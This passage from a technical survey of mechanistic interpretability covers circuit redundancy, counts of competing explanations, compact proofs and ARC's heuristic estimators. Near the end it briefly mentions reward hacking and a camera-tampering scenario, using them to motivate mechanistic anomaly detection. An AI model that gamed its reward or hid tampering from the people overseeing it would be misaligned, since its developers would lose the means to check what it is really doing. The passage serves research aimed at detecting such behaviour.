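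Some methods for finding circuits keep only the parts that affect the final output, so they can miss what causes the features in between. Mueller describes a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. It contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with no incoming edges, so it did not show how the model computed this feature. Mueller then searched for causes of the feature instead of the output, and found a chain from features for particular numbers to features for number sequences and then for increasing sequences.

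A later definition of causation, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, can deal with overdetermination. Very roughly, a variable is a cause under this definition if the effect depends on it when we fix some other variables at suitable values. If we fix a2 at 0, the output depends on a, so a is a cause. Finding the right variables to fix is difficult because there are so many combinations, more than 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small.

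It is unclear how often large models contain true overdetermination. As of Mueller (2024), nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model. When parts have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one part still makes a measurable difference. Preemption, however, was already well documented.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit were an early example of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports something similar in factual recall, where removing one attention layer made another increase its effect to compensate. This is surprising because layers are never removed in normal use. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads, including those of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the repair was incomplete, so removing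 them still caused a small but noticeable change. An ablation therefore tends to understate what such a head normally contributes.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the result depends on the direction of the test. A researcher can corrupt one part in a clean run, or restore one part in a corrupted run. The two effects differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the part's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model:

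effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

In this example, the max network has the copied unit, the clean input is (0.7, 0.4) and the corrupted input is (0.55, 0.55). Corrupting a in the clean run has no effect. Restoring a in the corrupted run raises the output from 0.55 to 0.7, an effect of 0.15, so the interaction is −0.15.

In GPT-2 small, restoring one of the name mover heads raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting the same head lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, because the interaction was −2.28, and the head ranked twelfth by this measure. Four of the backup heads fell from ranks 4–12 when heads were restored to ranks 15–128 when they were corrupted.

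Restoring heads one at a time has the opposite weakness. It gives almost no weight to the heads that detect the repeated name, because the corrupted prompts contain three different names and so have no repetition. These results support Mueller's recommendation to test in both directions.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that "backup" is a misleading name for some of these heads. Three of the four that behave most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were knocked out. Another head fits the name better, since its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were knocked out.

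Their measurements help explain why knocking out a whole model can do less damage than knocking out a circuit, as Shi and colleagues had noticed. Corrupting the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Whether the heads outside the circuit help with the task depends on the state of the circuit, since they add 1.44 to the logit difference when it is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is corrupted.

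### Two inputs that are always equal

Redundant inputs cause a different problem. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that copies its first input, x1, to a middle variable and then to the output. The second input, x2, does not affect the output. The behaviour to explain covers only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), where x1 and x2 are equal.

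Consider an algorithm that copies a single input, Y1, to a middle variable and then to its output. The obvious match for Y1 is x1, but matching it to x2 also passes every test, because x1 and x2 are equal on every input in the set and any intervention on the middle variable has the same effect in both models. The algorithm therefore counts as a causal abstraction even though it implies that the output comes from x2. On the input (1, 0), which is outside the set, it would predict 0, but the model would output 1.

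One reply to the post argued that every causal model needs assumptions about its inputs. For any abstraction that holds on some set of inputs, one can invent another underlying model that behaves the same on that set but breaks the abstraction on another input. The author agreed, but said the puzzle was that the algorithm misdescribes what happens inside the model even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that the failure on (1, 0) only makes the error visible.

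Another reply defended explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, if they state the condition, in this case x1 = x2. The author answered that adding the condition would make the predictions correct but would not make the explanation good.

When its two inputs are equal, the max network returns their common value, just as a model that copies one input does. But in the max network both inputs matter equally. If both are 0.5, lowering either one alone leaves the output at 0.5, and raising either one alone increases it. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to change one input without the other, even though the behaviour being explained covers only equal inputs. A definition of mechanism therefore has to allow interventions beyond the inputs it explains.

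### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria ever single out one explanation. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible set of values for its parameters. They distinguished two strategies for finding an explanation. One is to find a circuit and then interpret its parts ("where-then-what"), and the other is to start with an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network ("what-then-where").

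The max network shows that each step of where-then-what can have several answers. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, the network computes "or", outputting 1 if at least one input is 1. Suppose we count any output of at least 0.5 as a 1 and set the units outside the circuit to zero. Four of the seven possible groups of hidden units then give the right answer on every input: c alone, c with a, c with b, and all three.

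Unit c also has more than one interpretation. Its activation is the number of inputs that are 1. If we set a threshold between 0 and 1, c means "at least one input is 1". If we set it between 1 and 2, c means "both inputs are 1", and the network outputs 1 if only the first input is 1 (unit a), only the second is (unit b), or both are (unit c). Both accounts fit all four inputs, but an interchange intervention can rule out the second. "Both inputs are 1" is false for (1, 0) and for (0, 0), so the second account predicts that moving c = 1 from a run on (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0) will leave the output at 0. The output is instead 0.5, which counts as 1.

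Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit. They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer on every input when run without the rest of the network. On average, each of these circuits had 536 consistent interpretations.

Interchange interventions did not settle the matter. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms:

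- Check that at least one input is 1, check that they are not both 1, and require both conditions.
- Check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either.

Both algorithms had alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, 159 in total. But Méloux and colleagues' formal definition involves swapping one variable at a time, so some of these alignments might fail if several variables were swapped together.

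The totals also make the explanations look more varied than they are. In another network, four of 56 candidate formulas had perfect alignments. All four are ways of writing "at least one, but not both", and two of them assign the same units to the same conditions with 0 and 1 swapped. Across similar networks, an average of 2.7 algorithms fitted perfectly, which is still more than one but far fewer than the tens of thousands of interpretations.

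Larger networks had more explanations. As hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each function. The number fell significantly for up to four functions, with no clear decline beyond that. Training to a much lower error ruled out only a few algorithms.

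### Different circuits in the same language model

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for several that perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit still ranked the right name above the other one on every prompt. When Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

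One explanation for why several mechanisms fit the same behaviour is that a model has an enormous number of possible subsets of edges. If the edges' contributions are roughly additive, many different subsets will have nearly the same total. The answer changes only if the total shifts enough to favour the other name, so small differences between subsets don't change it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid mechanisms and that no small core is essential. Some of their results suggest otherwise, since a core of 11 edges shared by their circuits was over 90% accurate on its own.

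They reduced this core to a chain of three edges that runs from the input through the first MLP and a single attention head to the output. In isolation, this chain was 86.7% accurate. But according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the head is one of the two negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely in the intact model. A circuit can evidently perform a task in isolation through a part that works against the task in the full model. High accuracy in isolation therefore shows that a subgraph *could* produce the behaviour, but showing that it normally does requires more evidence.

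In the full model, cutting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing edges one at a time would therefore miss all three. Chen and colleagues also found accurate circuits without any of these edges, but only when they split the prompts by the order of the names. This made the task much easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by outputting the first name, without detecting which name is repeated. On the mixed prompts, circuits without the three edges were only 52.3% accurate.

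Many of the competing circuits exist because the test is lenient. When the search method only rewarded choosing the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6%. The lowest overlap rose to 34% when the method had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret such differences more mildly, concluding that a search draws one circuit from a class of interchangeable ones. The circuits they found for copying sequences differed even when they repeated the search on tokens of similar frequency. But in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different parts. The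 tests then found differences in both structure and function.

The same question applies to groups of neurons. In one published demonstration, removing 18 neurons made a language model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". The riddle asks about a character related to Simba, so identifying Simba is an intermediate step. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports similar experiments on three smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons so that all 4,096 subsets could be tested. The experiments gave the neurons their activations from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step.

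Changing the whole group made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to do this. This was more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, so I would compare this to a close election, in which any of several small groups of voters could have changed the result. Changing an answer by editing a group of neurons is therefore weak evidence that the group is special, and finding two such groups doesn't mean that the model has two separate mechanisms.

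### Accepting several explanations or asking for more

One response is to accept that a behaviour can have several explanations and choose the most useful one. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The comparison only works if the explanations of a network also make identical predictions, including about interventions. The accounts of unit c as "at least one" and "both" make different predictions, so further tests could distinguish them.

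Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a procedure. They start with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations, and score each intervention by how far it departs from what was observed. They then repeatedly run an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree and discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result. They stop when the remaining candidates agree on every allowed intervention with a score up to a chosen limit, so any of them can be used for questions within that limit.

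They tested this on networks that read three-digit images in which the colour of the ink always matched the size of the digit. A network could therefore succeed by reading either shapes or colours, much as in the puzzle about equal inputs. The procedure needed 13.6 interventions per image on average, but its guarantee depends on the true model being among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, some certificates were wrong and the procedure gave no warning. Running 20 extra random interventions exposed 69% of these wrong certificates.

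Another response is to add criteria until fewer explanations pass. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an otherwise sound explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the network's whole state and give a causal reason for any part it leaves out. Li and Subramani would also require a circuit to be both consistent across prompts and specific to its task, but neither kind of circuit they tested met both requirements.

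Hu and colleagues argue that no single test will be enough and that the field needs a "logic of inference", a set of rules for what each kind of evidence can establish. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measure it, and add five principles:

- Treat the choice of object, such as neurons or circuits, as a hypothesis.
- Separate information that is present in the network from information that the network uses.
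- Separate the fact that a part matters from the role it plays.
- Separate the roles of individual parts from how they are organised.
- Look for what stays the same across conditions and implementations, and reconsider the original choice of object in the light of it.

Experiments on mice show how the fourth principle can deal with redundancy. Before a planned movement, a region of the motor cortex is active on both sides of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Silencing one side alone might have suggested that that side was unimportant or that it could repair itself. Together, the experiments showed that each side can maintain the plan and restore the other.

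The principles are sensible guidelines for research, but they are not a definition. They do not specify when two explanations that fit the same experimental results count as the same mechanism.

### Mechanisms as classes of implementations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

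To make this precise, fix a set of variables, such as the units of a network, and a class Π of allowed alignment maps. An implementation of an interpretation A is any set of rules for these variables under which A is a faithful abstraction, using some map in Π. Let Π⁻¹(A) be the set of all implementations of A. The distance between two interpretations is

d(A₁, A₂) = Hausdorff distance between Π₁⁻¹(A₁) and Π₂⁻¹(A₂)

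The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other. Two interpretations are ε-approximately equivalent if d is less than ε.

For example, sum-and-gap is not equivalent to the bare rule "return the larger number". Every network that implements sum-and-gap also implements the bare rule, but a network that compares the inputs and copies one of them implements only the bare rule. This difference depends on which maps Π allows. If Π allows all maps, the theorem about unrestricted maps applies, so the definition can no longer distinguish algorithms that give the same outputs.

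Nobody can list all implementations of an interpretation, so the paper estimates equivalence with a score called congruity. It creates variants of two networks by changing parts outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the network's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

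On indirect object identification, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit across Pythia models of different sizes and another in GPT-2. A researcher could therefore study Pythia-160M and expect the interpretation to hold for Pythia-2.8B, which is about 17 times larger.

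The paper also measured congruity between two tasks, GPT-2's prediction of ordinary text and its identification of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The score was 0.48 for all tokens, about the same for articles and prepositions, and higher for closing brackets and the punctuation at the end of a sentence. The higher score for sentence endings is plausible, since predicting them depends heavily on grammar, but we cannot tell from a similarity score what the shared computation is.

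The paper proves that similar activations imply similar interpretations, up to certain errors. One of these errors is the compression of each interpretation, which is the largest distance between any two of its implementations. An interpretation that leaves out a lot can have very different implementations, and similar activations are then weak evidence that two networks share a mechanism.

A more practical weakness is that the method needs a circuit to begin with, to identify which parts can be changed without affecting the interpretation. If Chen and colleagues are right that a task can have several nearly separate circuits, a part that is safe to change for one circuit may be essential to another. So although the definition removes the need to choose a single implementation, applying it to a trained network still requires choosing a circuit.

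## Proofs and heuristic arguments as explanations

The max network returns the larger of two positive numbers because a + b is the gap between them and c is their sum. This explanation is also a proof, since it derives the output from the weights for every pair of positive inputs. Some researchers generalise this and define a mechanism as whatever structure in a network lets one derive its behaviour, whether or not a person can follow the derivation. A computer can check a derivation with millions of steps, so this approach could in principle cover networks whose algorithms nobody could describe.

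Running a network on every possible input proves what it does but doesn't explain why. A useful derivation has to be much shorter than this exhaustive proof.

### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and no MLPs, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. They all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the next number down, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output.

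The aim was to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all possible inputs. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short compared with the program's calculations, so the length of a proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

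The longest proof requires running the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. A shorter one requires checking only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on every such sequence that can be made from a given sequence's numbers while keeping its largest and last number, it is also right on the given sequence. The shortest proofs use the whole interpretation. For example, the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last, so these proofs do not require checking every combination of the two.

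| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check the simple sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole interpretation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with cruder bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they have to ignore some details of the model and assume the worst about them. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation, except that the proof sets an unexplained part to whatever value makes the model perform worst, rather than to zero or its average.

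Understanding how the max network works helps us prove a tighter upper limit on its output. For inputs between 0 and 1, units a and b are each at most 1 and c is at most 2, so the output is at most (1 + 1 + 2) / 2 = 2. If we notice that a and b are never both positive, the limit falls to 1.5. If we also notice that when the inputs' sum is large, their difference must be small, so that a + b + c never exceeds 2, the limit falls to 1, which is the true maximum.

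Gross and colleagues found a similar pattern across 102 kinds of proof. Some of the short proofs treat the model's attention as depending on a single direction, which represents the size of each number. The more accurate this approximation was for a model, the better the guarantee tended to be, even for proofs of the same length. The trend was clearest in one type of proof, where the approximation's accuracy accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to score causal explanations found by other methods. A program computes a worst-case bound from the weights and the explanation, and a better explanation should give a tighter bound with less computation.

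This standard is precise, because anyone can check the proof and compare its length and its bound with those of another. But a valid proof need not follow the causal route through the network. In the max network, a − b always equals x1 − x2, so we can replace b with a − x1 + x2. For positive inputs, c is x1 + x2. The output is then

(a + a − x1 + x2 + x1 + x2) / 2 = a + x2

which is the larger input. This proof is correct and about as short as the usual one. It goes through the formula z = a + x2, which interventions on a refuted as an account of how the network computes its output. A proof shows that the weights guarantee a behaviour, and several different facts about the weights may be enough to do so.

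### Why noise defeats short proofs

The attention in these transformers depends on a product of four matrices. One direction in this product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole product with that direction in a proof loses very little. But multiplying the matrices takes many operations, so Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof by simplifying each matrix before multiplying. Each simplification introduced a small error, but the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

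A simpler case shows how this happens. Suppose we multiply a list of 32 random signs, each +1 or −1, by a 32-by-32 table of random signs. Each entry in the result is a sum of 32 terms that mostly cancel, so its typical size is √32, or about 5.7. A proof that doesn't use the values of the signs has to allow for all the terms having the same sign, so its bound is 32. After three such multiplications with different tables, the worst-case bound is about 181 times the typical size.

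We could calculate the exact result, but that is the work the proof was meant to avoid. The errors usually cancel only because nothing makes them line up, and it is hard to turn the absence of a pattern into a short proof. Gross and colleagues suspect that this problem is common in neural networks, and it should get worse with more layers. They suggest giving up the worst-case guarantee and estimating what the errors typically do.

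### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians already make estimates like this. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, the probability that both are true is about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to make this kind of reasoning as exact as proof. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use it to predict rare failures of AI systems. The presumption of independence is the rule that, if we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we should estimate the average of their product as

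E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Someone can later overturn the presumption by pointing out a relationship. If x is a prime above 2, for example, x + 2 must be odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate for twin primes by about 30%. The revision is more drastic for pairs of primes that differ by 1. The same reasoning predicts just as many of these, until we notice that one number in each pair is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

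A heuristic estimator is a program that would apply the rule systematically. In the notation of a later paper, G(Y | π) is its estimate of a mathematical quantity Y in the light of a set of arguments π. It resembles a program that checks proofs, in that someone else has to supply the arguments. But a proof checker gives no answer until it receives a valid proof, while an estimator always gives a best guess. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

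- **Constants:** the estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity:** the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs:** given a proof that Y is at least 0, the estimate of Y is at least 0, whatever other arguments it receives.
- **Irrelevant arguments:** an argument that has no bearing on Y leaves the estimate unchanged.
- **Repetition and order:** repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
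- **Presumption of independence:** if no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The paper states only four of these formally. It leaves open what makes an argument irrelevant and when an argument counts as relating two quantities.

For the max network, let Y be the variance of the output when both inputs are uniform on [0,1]. Units a and b each have a variance of 1/18, and c has a variance of 1/6. If we presume that the three are independent, their variances add up. The output is half their sum, so we divide by 4:

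G(Y | no arguments) = (1/18 + 1/18 + 1/6) / 4 = 5/72

Now let π point out that a and b are never both positive. Their product is therefore always 0, while the product of their averages is 1/36, so their covariance is −1/36. A covariance counts twice in the variance of a sum, which gives

G(Y | π) = 5/72 + 2 × (−1/36) / 4 = 1/18

This is the exact answer. Unit c is not independent of the other two, since a sum close to 2 means the gap must be close to 0. But its covariance with each of them happens to be 0, so the presumption introduces no error here.

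On this account, the fact that a and b never overlap is part of the mechanism behind the variance but not the average output, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the units are related. An argument explains one quantity, and a different quantity may need a different argument, even for the same network and inputs.

### Why sampling is not an explanation

We could also estimate the variance by running the network on a thousand random inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this method inductive, because it assumes that the other inputs behave like the ones in the sample. Sampling would work equally well if someone had scrambled the network's code beyond recognition, so it cannot depend on understanding the network's structure. They want deductive estimators, which start from the definition of the quantity.

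*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates deductive estimation by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. There is no reason to expect any digit more than another, so each is estimated at 4.5 and the sum of all twenty at 90. Computing the first digit, which is 5, raises the estimated sum to 90.5. The estimates for the other nineteen digits stay the same, whereas someone who treated the first digit as a sample would raise those too. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum of 78.

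The distinction is hard to define. Banning randomness would not be enough, since a program could choose its sample by a fixed but complicated rule and reveal no more about the structure. The 2022 paper gives no formal definition of a deductive estimator. It acknowledges that checking every input is deductive, but describes it as a bad explanation because each of its many steps seems to work out by coincidence. ARC later tried to turn this judgement into a score with surprise accounting.

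Heuristic arguments can explain much of what networks do only if most regularities have such an argument. The 2022 paper supports this idea with an example from the history of mathematics. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4. The pattern had no obvious explanation, but mathematicians eventually found a heuristic one. The paper predicts that nearly all such patterns will turn out to have heuristic explanations, including many that nobody can prove. That prediction is about the mathematics people have found so far, and trained networks may have regularities of a different kind.

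### Mean, covariance and cumulant propagation

The simplest estimators work through a computation one step at a time. Mean propagation keeps only the average of each quantity. It adds the averages at each addition, which is always correct, and multiplies them at each multiplication, which assumes the quantities are independent. If x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, mean propagation estimates the average of x × x as 0, but the true average is 1.

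Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of quantities varies together, so it gets this example right. The covariances of a product depend on how three quantities are related. To calculate them, the method assumes that the three quantities follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve for several variables, which makes the fewest assumptions beyond the known averages and covariances.

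Cumulant propagation extends this to larger groups. A cumulant measures the part of a relationship that smaller groups don't account for. The first cumulant of a quantity is its average, and the cumulant of two quantities is their covariance. For three, it is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

Cumulant propagation computes the cumulants of each new quantity from those of earlier quantities and sets any that it does not track to 0. Suppose X and Y are independent random signs and Z is their product. Every pair is independent, so all the covariances are 0, but XYZ is always 1. Their third cumulant is therefore 1, which captures a relationship that covariance propagation would miss.

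Christiano and colleagues define these methods for computations built from additions and multiplications, but the idea also applies to ReLU. In the max network, unit a applies ReLU to x1 − x2, which has an average of 0, so mean propagation estimates the average of a as 0. If we also use the variance of x1 − x2, which is 1/6, and assume that x1 − x2 is normally distributed, the estimate becomes 0.163. The fourth cumulant corrects for the real distribution being triangular, not normal.

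| What we track | Average of a | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0 | 0.5 |
| Averages and covariances | 0.1629 | 0.6633 |
| Cumulants up to the fourth | 0.1669 | 0.6669 |
| Exact value | 0.1667 | 0.6667 |

According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), cumulant propagation beats random sampling on wide networks with random weights. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such methods can do at least as well as sampling for any architecture.

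A network with a million units has half a trillion pairs of units, so tracking every covariance takes a lot of computation, and there are far more groups of three or more. In the sparse version of the method, an argument is therefore a list of the cumulants worth tracking. The argument that corrected the variance of the max network contains the variances and one other entry, the pair (a, b).

Leaving cumulants out can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. We know that X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but we have not calculated the covariance of X and Z. If we set it to 0, our estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

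1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 = −1.2

A square can't have a negative average. Since X and Z are both closely tied to Y, a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. But Christiano and colleagues know of no similar fix for higher cumulants that doesn't take an exponential amount of computation. Rounding negative estimates up to 0 would discard the information behind them and, in its simple form, break linearity. So cumulant propagation has every property on their list except respect for proofs.

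### Misleading arguments

Unlike a valid proof, a valid heuristic argument can make us more wrong. Suppose Y is the sum of three unknown signs, each +1 or −1, so our first estimate is 0. Proving that the first sign is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are −1, the true sum is −1, so the first estimate was closer.

Someone who chooses the arguments can exploit this by revealing only the positive terms of a sum. Letting an opponent reveal the negative terms doesn't help. Suppose 100 terms of +2 and 200 terms of −1 add up to 0. If the two sides take turns revealing one term each, the estimate rises by 1 each round and reaches 100 by the time the positive terms run out. Christiano and colleagues give an infinite version in which the estimate keeps rising for ever, although the true sum is finite. They think these failures occur only with badly behaved quantities, and that an estimate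 can still be reasonable if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

If we define the mechanism as any argument that leads to an accurate estimate, a lopsided selection of facts could qualify because its errors happen to cancel. The estimator would need some way to evaluate the quality of an argument as well as its conclusion.

### Errors that nobody could have predicted

The six properties do not determine how to combine several arguments into one estimate. Christiano and colleagues (2024) look for a further property that would determine this. They start from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If we could foresee that the next argument would raise our estimate, we should have raised it already.

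One version is iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the max network, pointing out the covariance of a and b lowers the estimated variance from 5/72 to 1/18. Before considering that argument, the best guess at what the estimate will be afterwards should still be 5/72. A second version, called error orthogonality, requires the error to be unrelated to every other estimate based on the same arguments or fewer. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π, then for any quantity X

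G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

Otherwise, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

These properties are appealing but hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting questions about its own output and copying in the required answer. The equations also give little guidance on how the estimator should handle simple quantities, since every equation involves the estimator's own code.

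The paper therefore tries a more concrete property, accuracy. It chooses a distribution of similar quantities Y and requires that, on average over this distribution,

(Y − G(Y | Π)) × X = 0

for each of several simple predictors X. With X = 1, this means that the errors average out to zero. Linear regression can combine any set of estimates in a way that meets this requirement, if one knows how they are correlated.

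Two test problems show why this is not enough. The first is to estimate the average product of many correlated normal variables. The exact answer is a sum of exponentially many terms, and a simple estimate adds up only some of them. Finding the right weights for combining even two such estimates is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. An approximate method exists, but it can become very slow when the estimates overlap heavily.

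The second problem is to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of picking one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Different independence assumptions give three quick estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole table. Regression combines them accurately, but the combined estimate is negative for a 3-by-3 table with one 1 and eight 0s, whose permanent is 0. A table without negative numbers can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-table estimate gives the right answer for this table and never gives a negative answer for a table without negative numbers, but it fails the test of accuracy.

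Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is the wrong way to make the principle exact, partly because the choice of distribution is arbitrary. They also describe an estimator for logic circuits that combines linearity with respect for proofs, the property that cumulant propagation lacks, but its estimates change when it receives uninformative arguments. They have not found a satisfactory replacement for accuracy, and finding an estimator that combines arguments sensibly remains an open problem.

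### Right answers for unusual reasons

Heuristic arguments might also show when a network gets an answer right for an unusual reason. For example, a model that predicts what a camera will record might normally predict a smiling face because its other information indicates that a smiling person is in the room. On one input, it might predict the same image because that information indicates that someone is tampering with the camera. Both predictions may be correct, so comparing them with the recordings would not show that the reasons differ.

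Christiano and colleagues call the second input a mechanistic anomaly. The model has low loss on it, but for a different reason than it has low average loss on the training distribution. To detect such cases, one would first find a set of arguments Π that explains the low average loss, meaning that G(average loss | Π) is low, and then check whether Π also explains the low loss on the new input. If the arguments depend on the camera showing what is in the room, they give no reason to expect a correct prediction when someone has tampered with the camera.

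A harmless example shows what is still missing. Let us add a unit to the max network so that it also works for negative numbers:

- e = ReLU(−x1 − x2)
- z = (a + b + c − e) / 2

For positive inputs, e is always 0, so we can leave it out and explain the behaviour on the unit square in the usual way, with a + b as the gap and c as the sum. On the inputs −1 and −2, a is 1, b and c are 0, and e is 3, so the output is −1, which is correct. This input is an anomaly because the usual explanation, which leaves out e, would give 0.5.

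But we could also have explained the behaviour on the unit square by saying that c − e is the sum of the inputs. This explanation is equally true and also covers −1 and −2, so they would no longer be anomalous. Whether an input is anomalous depends on which explanation of the normal behaviour we choose. We could settle this case by always choosing the shortest explanation, but then we would also flag every harmless extension of what the network does in training.

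*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent post, gives the views of one researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) rather than those of the organisation. He writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He expects a working method would fix reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. But he cannot explain how the method would work and doubts that any of his colleagues can, although many remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it works on the earlier step of explaining why a model's average loss is low.

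## Scoring explanations by surprise and by prediction without sampling

To explain why a network's average loss is low, we need a way to judge when the explanation is good enough. ARC treats an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of the model's performance, meaning a number deduced from the weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes two ways to score such an estimate. The first compares its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The second, surprise accounting, measures how surprising the model's performance is once we have the explanation.

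### Counting surprise in bits

If a check had a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of coming out as it did, its result carries k bits of surprise. Calling a coin toss correctly is worth one bit. The score of an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts every fact about the weights that we had to look up and could not have predicted. Steps that hold for any weights, such as algebra, add nothing to this term. The second term is the part of the model's performance that the explanation leaves unexplained.

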